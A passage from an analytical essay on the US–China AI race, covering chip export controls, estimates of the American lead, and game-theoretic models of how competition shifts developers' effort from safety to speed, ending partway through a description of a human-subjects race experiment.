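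In Washington, Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry, but the argument behind this was already familiar. Mateusz quotes Altman's warning to the Senate in May 2023 that regulation could slow American industry so much that China or someone else would make faster progress, and a similar remark from 2021 by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. DeepSeek gave people who already held this view a good example, but it would be hard to show that it changed the course of American policy.

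### What China's leadership wants

An American effort to beat China to AGI could prompt China's government to start racing if it hasn't already. If it has, its pace may depend little on what American developers do.

Most specialists who have studied the question think Beijing mainly wants to put AI to wide use. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a committee of the House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology in manufacturing, health care, research and public services, and that AGI is not their goal. China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 fits this description. It set a target of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but no comparable target for reaching AGI. Mateusz found in early 2025 that the Communist Party had taken no clear position on AI that could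 dominate the world, and that AI was one of its many priorities. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung) still judged that China did not "yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes the Chinese Communist Party as highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. Its evidence is that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, that Chinese military strategists see AI as the way to catch up with and then surpass the American armed forces, and that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded laboratories trying to build frontier AI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has called AGI his company's aim, and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that his company's ultimate goal was superintelligence.

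These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a government can want the strongest AI industry in the world without putting all its resources into one invention. Anthropic also says that Beijing gives high priority to spreading AI through the economy, and Chan says that China's army and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence. The American commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024 went further and presented China as a competitor in the race to AGI. Mateusz repeats the journalist Garrison Lovely's criticism that the commission cited no evidence that China intended to race for AGI.

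China's chip shortage weakens all of this evidence. A government that couldn't supply a gigantic training run would have good reason to emphasise applications even if it wanted AGI. How China allocates the chips it has might be better evidence than its plans. In late 2026 DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.AI were still building separate models, several of them on rented foreign computers, whereas a national crash programme would probably have pooled their resources. The evidence therefore suggests that the leadership currently aims for wide use of AI, but it is a poor guide to what Beijing would do if chips became plentiful or if it came to believe that the United States was about to reach superintelligence.

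### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead in late 2026 range from about three to nine months, depending on the model and the test. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier.

Opinion then shifted quickly. When the Beijing start-up Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in July, analysts said the gap with American models could shrink to weeks (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Days later, CAISI and its British counterpart published tests of K3's cyber capabilities, including its ability to turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an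 average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

A model can thus nearly match the leading ones in general use but be far behind in an ability that governments care about. In October, the research group Epoch AI found a middling gap in cybersecurity, where the best model with downloadable weights did about as well as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports the shortest gap. Moonshot's latest model matched an American one within 93 days on one index, but it still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on another.

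All these figures compare released models, so they miss whatever American companies are using internally. They also show no clear trend. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap varying from four months to fourteen. China has kept up with a fast-moving frontier. It has behaved like a follower that thinks it can catch up, and American policy since 2022 has aimed to make that less likely.

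### Chip controls as a test

In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, and it has revised the rules repeatedly since. These controls are the closest thing to an experiment on a rival in an AI race. They should discourage China from competing, because they make it harder to turn money into AI. But they also give Beijing a reason to build its own chip industry, and Beijing can infer from them how much Washington thinks is at stake.

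Suppose the two sides in the contest for a prize of 100 start level, and a control then halves what the follower gets for each unit it spends. As in the earlier two-to-one example, each side's spending falls from 25 to about 22, and the follower's chance of winning falls to about 33%. If the control also convinces the follower that the prize is worth 109, it spends 25 again, but its chance of winning rises only to about 35%. It would have an even chance only if it valued the prize at 200 and spent 50. A control can therefore raise a rival's spending and still slow the rival down, so a surge in Chinese spending wouldn't show that the controls had failed.

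Purchases of chip-making machines in China rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to nearly $50 billion in 2024, according to SEMI, the chip equipment industry's association. In May 2024 Beijing set up its third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two funds together. Export controls can't explain all of the increase. Anthropic points out that Beijing was already investing heavily in chips years earlier, and the first fund dates from 2014. Chinese companies also bought some of the machines to stockpile them before further restrictions. Still, the timing and size of the increase suggest that the controls added to China's existing drive.

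China's chip output has risen too, though much less for AI chips. China made 324 billion chips in 2022 and 451 billion in 2024, according to its statistics bureau, but most were simple chips for products such as cars and appliances. Anthropic cites an analysis of the published plans of Nvidia and Huawei, China's main producer of AI chips. The analysis projected that Huawei would make only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

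Huawei's output could grow even as its share falls. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the amount of new AI computing capacity added worldwide is growing about 2.5 times a year. If Nvidia's output grows that fast, a drop in Huawei's share from 4% to 2% would still leave Huawei making about a quarter more in 2027 than in 2026, though not enough to catch up. Bogaart and colleagues also report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

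The effect on Chinese models is harder to measure because smugglers and Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their main models on American chips in South-East Asia, which the rules allowed because they covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Chinese developers also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic attributes the closeness of the race to these workarounds and to Chinese talent.

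Scarcity has also pushed Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 chips of a type that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the 2022 rules. Some critics therefore worry that the controls are spurring Chinese innovation. Anthropic replies that companies find better methods by running experiments, which take computing power, and that companies with more chips gain more from a better method. This seems right for lasting advantage, although it doesn't rule out an occasional surprise like R1. Liang said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which suggests that the controls have had some effect.

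### The rule of 19 November 2026

The American government has now restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the new rule was meant to stop these companies from evading the limits on chip shipments through data centres in third countries. Under the rule, which took effect on 19 November, suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips for data centres that offer "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American buyers (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

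A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gave the first account of its effects, citing people familiar with the companies. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November, but the release could now slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

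These are forecasts by unnamed people, and Moonshot's depends on a complete loss of access that hasn't happened. Z.AI's delay also began before the rule, and one source blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic were responding to a close follower by making themselves harder to follow, which is a different kind of reaction from Google's code red. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both sides. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could reach nine months, which is hardly more than CAISI measured in April.

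Z.AI has released GLM-5.4, a model about a quarter of the size planned for GLM-5.5. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If that is true, it is another example of a developer economising because it has to.

The rule may also help American developers go faster. The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia were approaching American clients to replace the Chinese ones, and that the hourly price of renting one of Nvidia's best chips had dropped 7% since the end of October. The price may have fallen for other reasons, but a rule that takes computing power away from Chinese developers and makes it cheaper for American ones would widen the American lead without slowing the race as a whole.

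It's unclear whether looser controls would make China less eager for its own chips. In July 2025 the United States let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, after blocking them in April. Within weeks Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying it. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company as saying that importing American chips would not slow the push for self-sufficiency. The Chinese government may have wanted independence all along, in which case the controls did little to strengthen that push. Or the controls may have persuaded it that it can never rely on American supplies, and if so, relaxing them now won't undo the effect.

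### The case for keeping a lead

Anthropic makes the strongest recent case for an American lead by describing two versions of 2028, when it expects AI to be transforming economies and armies. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the gap is growing. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI and repair their computer systems before attackers have equally strong tools. In the second, the United States has done little. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China has put them to use faster in its economy, army and surveillance of its own citizens.

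Anthropic bases part of its case on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026 that could find and combine software flaws by itself. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone repaired the flaws.

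Anthropic also argues that a lead is good for safety. When rivals are close, companies are under more pressure to skip tests and governments are more reluctant to regulate, so a larger lead should allow more caution. It would also give the United States more leverage to get Beijing to cooperate on safety. Most of Anthropic's proposals would slow the follower without requiring the leader to speed up, which answers a common objection to racing. The company has an obvious commercial interest in weaker Chinese competition, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

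The argument depends on the leader using its lead to be careful. In Anthropic's good scenario, American laboratories keep making large jumps in capability and the lead keeps growing, which isn't what a leader would do if it were using its lead that way. And if the United States has several developers at the frontier, a two-year lead over China does nothing to relieve the pressure they put on each other, such as the pressure ChatGPT put on Google.

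### The case that racing defeats itself

Besides war and loss of control, Katzke and Futerman see a third danger in a race to superintelligence. A country that raced to protect liberal democracy from China could lose it at home, even if it won the race. A handful of people would control a machine able to overpower the rest of the country, and the state would have built it in haste and secrecy, with little chance for the public to influence it.

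Katzke and Futerman's account of the war risk applies to Anthropic's plan. They say that a rival has reason to attack a superintelligence project unless it doesn't understand the project's importance, doesn't know about it, or thinks it can win the race itself. A lead of 12 to 24 months would rule out the third condition, which requires a close race, and leave the leader relying on the rival's ignorance. A larger lead therefore reduces the pressure on safety standards but gives the losing side more reason for sabotage or war. Anthropic describes an overwhelming advantage as a deterrent to aggression. It also quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who, after Mythos Preview, compared China to a side still sharpening its swords against a "fully automatic Gatling gun". A government that felt so outmatched might panic instead of being deterred.

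Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put more weight on how rivals respond. They argue that a country that races signals to its rival that racing is necessary, and makes the rival less likely to believe that both could hold back. They also answer the claim that a fast takeoff would turn a small lead into a decisive one, arguing that dominance requires somebody to remain in control of the leading system and that very fast progress makes this difficult. They think no country is ever certain that its rival will race no matter what, and they do not say what a country should do if it were.

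Those who defend seeking a lead in AI can reply that the United States may be close to a race already. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave three signs that no race to AGI was under way: governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many of the best models had downloadable weights. The third sign is now less reassuring, because Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories seem to keep their best models to themselves, although Moonshot still publishes the weights of its leading models. With companies competing this hard, a country could also be in a race its government did not choose to enter.

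One could also reply that the critics are attacking a policy few people defend. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the United States could pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, and chip controls could be part of that. This distinction was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. Anthropic expects "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, and a lead in that technology is hard to distinguish from a lead in the race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues would add that the United States might lose the race.

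The critics are a small, overlapping group. Dung co-wrote two of these papers and contributed to Roussel and colleagues' study of the same choice, and Katzke and Mateusz both worked at Convergence Analysis. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. Their conclusions also depend on payoffs they chose. In Katzke and Futerman's table, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a lone racer gets 2 while its rival gets 0. With those numbers, holding back is better whenever the rival has more than a one in nine chance of doing the same. If a government valued a lone victory at 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to be more than one in two.

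Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a self-interested state chooses to build superintelligence despite the risk. The United States is about to build it and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It believes that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. But American restraint, perhaps together with an agreement that each side could check, could lower the chance that China builds it. If that chance fell below 10%, the same reasoning would favour stopping.

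The chip controls can't provide that number, because they show how China responds to obstruction, not to restraint. American developers have rarely slowed down in a way that Chinese developers could see and respond to. Anthropic's delay of its next training run is too recent and probably too short to have had a visible effect.

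## How does competition divide effort between capability and safety?

Besides choosing how hard to work, as in the contests above, developers have to choose what to work on. A chip that is running safety tests can't be training a stronger model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Researchers often use the term "alignment tax" for what a developer gives up by doing safety work. Even a selfish developer has a reason to do this work, because in the scenario that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes, it helps determine whether the winner gets a valuable system or a catastrophe.

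In most models of this choice, rivalry for a large prize shifts effort towards speed. The models differ in how large the shift is and what would reduce it.

### Cutting corners to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Several developers are trying to build the first transformative AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because their systems are never switched on.

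Building a safe AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A developer whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, developers don't care who wins as long as the AI is safe. If e is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the next developer by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the follower, since that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. So the follower undercuts the leader if

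s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore lowers its safety to Δ/e, where the follower no longer gains by undercutting it. If Δ is at least as large as e, the leader can maintain complete safety. When e is 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4, and so a 60% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.5 gives complete safety. If the two developers are level, neither takes any precautions.

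With the lead of 0.2, both developers would be better off if the leader could stay at complete safety. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.4, and the follower 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the follower could then win by choosing a safety level just under 0.8, which would give it almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. The leader reduces its own safety level to prevent this, and the follower loses.

This is a formal version of Anthropic's argument that a large lead allows more caution. The argument holds in the model because a leader gains nothing by winning sooner or by a wider margin than it needs, so it uses its whole lead for safety. A real company can also use a lead to earn revenue earlier or to extend the lead.

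### More rivals, more enmity and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the danger when capabilities are secret. In their model, the capabilities of n developers are distributed evenly from 0 to µ, and a high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. If developers don't know even their own capabilities, they all choose the same safety level, µ/(en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.

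The number of rivals affects how often a developer suffers from its own carelessness. If a developer lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the extra danger harms it only if it would have won anyway, and with n developers the chance of that is 1/n, which falls as rivals are added.

Setting µ to 2 in the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

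| | No capabilities known | Each knows only its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two developers, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five developers, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five developers, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between developers raises the danger because it makes losing to a safe rival worse. Information about capabilities can also raise it, because a developer that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning, whereas one that knows nothing about its own capability has less reason to. If capabilities are private, only weak developers are reckless, so a reckless one wins only when all the others are weak too. If they are public, the winner is reckless whenever the runner-up is close. When capabilities vary widely, a reckless winner is therefore more likely in the public case, because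 a close runner-up is more likely than a whole field of weak developers.

There are exceptions. When µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, two developers face a 42% chance of disaster if their capabilities are public and 56% if they are private. Extra rivals can also reduce the danger when capabilities are private and skill matters a lot. When µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two developers to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%, because the winner is less likely to be a weak developer.

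Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the result about public information depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. In their model, luck also affects who wins, and a lead of d in the score multiplies a state's odds of winning by exp(md), where m measures how decisive the race is. If m is 6 and one of two equal states gives up 0.1 of its safety while the other does not, the first state's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 65%.

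In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above 6, and safer below that. When luck matters more, two states that know they are equally capable gain less by cutting corners on safety, so both quickly become more careful. States that don't know each other's capabilities change their behaviour more slowly, and the weak ones keep taking risks. In the model, states that don't know even their own capabilities are still at least as safe as those that know only their own, though few real states know so little.

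They illustrate this with two Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly instead of giving up. In 1961 it discovered that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40. If American officials had been able to see the Soviet arsenal, they would have had less reason to hurry. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, showed publicly that a rival was close, and it led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite programme that he had not treated as urgent. Both cases fit the model's account of who hurries, but missile and satellite counts are weak evidence of how many precautions anyone skipped.

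The short leads and frequent overtaking in the AI market suggest that the race among companies isn't very decisive, which favours openness about capabilities. But developers base their precautions on what they believe, and those who expect a fast takeoff think even a small lead could be decisive.

Emery-Xu and colleagues drop another assumption that fits AI badly, that only the winner can cause a disaster. AI companies that are behind also train and release powerful models. When the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster, each side invests less in safety, because its precautions partly protect its rival's victory. Each side cuts its safety by up to 45% when both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9, and neither side knows its own capability.

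In these models, public knowledge that a race is close makes it more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) finds that closeness can instead reduce the danger when states can wait until they understand a technology better. A capable follower that badly wants to stop its rival from winning may use the technology before it is safe, but it becomes more careful if it catches up. A weak or only moderately hostile follower holds back while it is behind, and the danger rises when it catches up. The danger of a narrowing gap may therefore depend on how the follower sees the leader.

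### What a month of delay is worth

Armstrong's model doesn't include time, so it can't be used to calculate how much competition speeds up developers. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates this for a scenario with three developers. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI outperforms human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

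In Gan's model, danger comes both from using a powerful system and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research lowers both kinds of danger at every later stage. Slowing down gives that research more time, but it also prolongs exposure to systems that are already dangerous. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add to the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down. At the learning rate Gan assumes, a year of safety research cuts the later danger by almost two thirds.

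Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe becomes likely, added up over the whole period. Let V be the hazard that one more month of delay removes if every developer takes it. A developer that delays alone removes only V/N, where N is the number of developers, because its own systems cause only that part of the danger. The delay costs it something in two ways:

- Its earnings come a month later. This costs r, the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25%.
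- It becomes less likely to win the prize. This costs κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. Gan sets π at one half.

The developer accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as these two costs together. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Under a common rule, everyone arrives a month later and nobody's odds change, so the condition is only V ≥ r. The difference between the two conditions is what competition adds. For three developers, the hurdle splits up as follows:

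| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5 |
| Total | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.3 |

Discounting would occur even if one owner controlled all three developers. The hazard externality arises because each developer counts only a third of the danger it causes. The contest part is a developer's gain from taking the prize from another, which is worth nothing to the three together because one of them will get it anyway.

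When the risk of catastrophe is 75%, removing 8.3% of the hazard lowers that risk by almost two percentage points. A developer in this race would therefore refuse a one-month delay even though everyone would be that much safer if all developers accepted it.

In Gan's model, the three racing developers each put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for them as a group, they put in 0.06% and finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. They can finish with so small a share because Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months.

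These numbers describe an assumed scenario. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also uses the example's 40% risk under strict safety regulation to set how fast safety research works. He assumes the 50% research share himself, then chooses κ so that the developers in the model will want to race at the 18-month pace. The 18 months is therefore an input, while the 69 months is a result. The 7.5% for the contest is the amount of rivalry needed to explain the assumed speed after accounting for discounting and the hazard externality.

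It is also hard to imagine a common rule that nearly stops capability research for years. Gan's calculation leaves out what customers would gain from better AI and what people outside the companies would lose in a catastrophe. If the rule could delay the end by no more than 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7% and the risk would be 47%, much lower than 75% but far above the 6% under the unlimited rule.

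### How much of the danger comes from the contest

A policy that makes the prize smaller could help a great deal if most of the danger comes from developers competing for it. If the danger comes mainly from developers not bearing all the harm they risk causing to others, they would also have to bear more of that harm.

Gan first removes the contest by giving each developer the same chance of the prize whenever it arrives. This cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction a common rule achieves. If he instead starts by making each developer count all the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33%. Removing the contest after that lowers it to 6%, so in this order the contest accounts for only 39% of the total reduction.

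The order matters because each force strengthens the other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger responds three times as strongly to any private gain from speed, including better odds of winning the prize. Averaging the two orders is a reasonable way to divide the effect between the forces, but someone predicting a policy's effect should use the order in which the policy would change things.

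Gan repeats the exercise with a starting risk of 25%:

| | Starting risk 75% | Starting risk 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Contest's share if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

With the lower starting risk, the hazard externality accounts for more of the gap on average than the contest does. The starting risk affects this split more than the length of the race does. Lengthening the race from 18 to 36 months at full speed raises the contest's average share only from 65% to 69%.

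When the starting risk is below about 12%, Gan can't fit the model to the assumed speed, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would make developers go faster than that. He cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5 to 10%. Someone who thought a full-speed race was only that dangerous wouldn't need rivalry to explain why companies move so fast. Gan argues that the risk in his scenario should be higher than general estimates because it assumes rapid progress towards AI that surpasses every expert. That is reasonable, but it makes the case for blaming competition strongest for people who already think the danger is very high.

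### What happens to better safety methods

Better safety methods make any given speed of AI development less dangerous, which makes going faster more attractive. This effect, called risk compensation, also happens with seat belts and bicycle helmets. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a model by Robert Trager and others, argues that the effect can be much stronger in AI because companies use the extra safety to outcompete each other.

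In Gan's model, if every developer has to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, developers race harder, putting all of the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk falls only from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%. The model probably exaggerates how hard real companies would race, because it ignores revenue from customers and leaves no computing power to serve them. Even so, an audit or a minimum safety budget doesn't reduce the reward for speed. Gan makes this point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but doesn't limit how fast its signatories develop AI.

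Developers also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. If they learned 25% more from each month of it, the risk at an unchanged speed would fall from 75% to 63%. In response, they would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, which would bring the risk back up to 66%. Across the improvements of this kind that Gan tried, the faster race cancels between 26 and 34% of the reduction in risk.

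Modeling Cooperation describes cases in which competition cancels the whole gain from a safety improvement. This can happen when companies start out fairly careful, because they can respond by becoming faster and more reckless. If companies are already going as fast as they can, any safety improvement makes them safer. Stafford and colleagues find that an improvement can even raise the total danger if it leads states to use a risky version of a technology that they would otherwise have left alone. Modeling Cooperation considers this possible in its own model but unlikely in practice.

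In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress in safety makes it easier for firms to hold back, but a race can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can build. In Gan's calculations, safety research still keeps most of its benefit, and a limit on speed would preserve more of it.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) finds that subsidizing safety-conscious developers doesn't reliably improve safety if they are only slightly more careful than their competitors.

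### A fourth developer

When Gan adds a fourth developer, the hurdle for accepting a month's delay rises from 8.3% to 10.6%. All four developers then put 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows. The race takes 14.6 months instead of 18, and the risk rises from 75% to 81%. With two developers, the risk is 53%.

The faster pace depends on how Gan counts the danger. In this calculation, four developers at a given speed are together only as dangerous as three, so each is responsible for a smaller share of the danger and ignores more of it. It seems more natural to assume that a fourth developer adds its own danger. When Gan assumes this instead, the hurdle falls slightly, to about 8%, because each developer has a smaller chance of the prize. Each can then slow down a little, but the total danger still rises with the number of developers in every case he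 calculated, up to five. Similarly, in Loury's patent race, each firm spends less as more firms enter, but the discovery still comes sooner.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, whereas Gan gives each new developer its own computing power. Each firm can put its share into speed or safety. When the industry is more fragmented, more of the pool goes into speed, AGI arrives sooner, and what they call doom is more likely.

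They also find that a firm can expect to benefit from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the firm expects AGI to do it more harm than good but races anyway. Suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to whoever builds it and nothing to the others, that doom costs every firm 200, and that there is a 40% chance of doom whoever wins. Winning is then worth −20 on average, and a rival's win is worth −80. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it wants to be the one. Dziuda suggests in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that firms in this position "may as well participate". This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI and build it at the same time, though they may also expect to be more careful than their rivals.

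Giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number and more dangerous when there are more. Limiting access to computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support that lets the remaining ones work on both safety and new capabilities. The model is also an argument for a public AI project that puts safety first, because private competitors may then become more careful. These results are harder to apply because nobody knows whether today's industry is above or below the critical number, which depends on how likely and how bad its firms think doom would be.

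### Sharing every discovery

Gan finds that if every developer published its capability findings immediately, this would slow them as much as a common rule would, without setting a speed limit. They would all work from the same frontier, so nobody could get ahead and there would be no contest. Publication would also remove the hazard externality. With three developers, one that did extra research would move the shared frontier only a third as far as it would have moved its own, so it would gain only a third as much from arriving earlier. Because it also counts only a third of the danger, it would weigh speed against danger in the same proportion as the three would if they decided together.

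Gan says that real open-source releases fall short of this. A company that publishes after a delay keeps a head start for that long, and it has a reason to hurry with any research it keeps private. His model leaves out that foreign rivals can read whatever domestic companies publish. A developer would also gain by hiding an important discovery while everyone else published theirs, so someone would have to enforce the arrangement.

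The danger in Gan's model is that developers lose control of their own systems. Openness could also worsen a different danger, that criminals or hostile states misuse what developers publish. Partial openness may bring none of the benefit. If followers can copy most of a leader's work but not its latest advance, the race stays close, and the models of leaders and followers predict the most effort in close races.

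This is consistent with Armstrong's finding that public information can be dangerous. In his model, developers know how capable their rivals are but can't use their rivals' discoveries. A follower that sees it is only slightly behind is tempted to take risks, but it wouldn't be behind if it got the leader's discoveries the same day.

### When customers notice the harm

Competition can also increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that buy access to the same language model and compete for customers. Its example is travel agencies whose chatbots may give bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. Each agency faces fines or a damaged reputation when its own chatbot makes mistakes, and can reduce those mistakes by paying for more training.

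In Tsoy's model, an agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its own costs and takes business from its rivals. Because part of its gain comes at their expense, it generally spends more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. In Gan's model, the same desire to take business from rivals makes developers hurry. Tsoy's agencies compete through safety because each one bears the harm it causes, and that harm raises its costs immediately. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes, which would hurt every agency regardless of which one was at fault.

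The company that supplies the language model has less incentive to invest in safety. Its safety training helps every agency, but it has to bargain with each one over fees and gets only part of the benefit, so it may spend too little. Much of frontier AI companies' business is supplying models in this way. Even for ordinary mistakes, competition may therefore improve the safety of the finished product more than that of the underlying model.

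Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competing firms may release AI too early to gain the advantage of being first, or wait too long so that they can learn from their rivals' experiments. Early release becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike. The leading AI companies use broadly similar methods, so they probably face more pressure to release early than to wait.

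## What do experiments and company records show about competition and safety?

Researchers can't observe the AI industry without competition, so they can test these models only indirectly. Some have put people and language models into simplified races, and economists have measured how racing affects the quality of work in another science. Company records are more direct evidence but harder to interpret, because companies face pressure from governments, investors and public scandals at the same time as they face pressure from rivals.

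### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and asked them to act as rival technology companies. Each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each player then saw the other's choice and position. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

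Players also earned a little in each round. Two Safe players got 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players got 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. But playing Unsafe also risked a setback that would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. Those who had always played Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and those who had played Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

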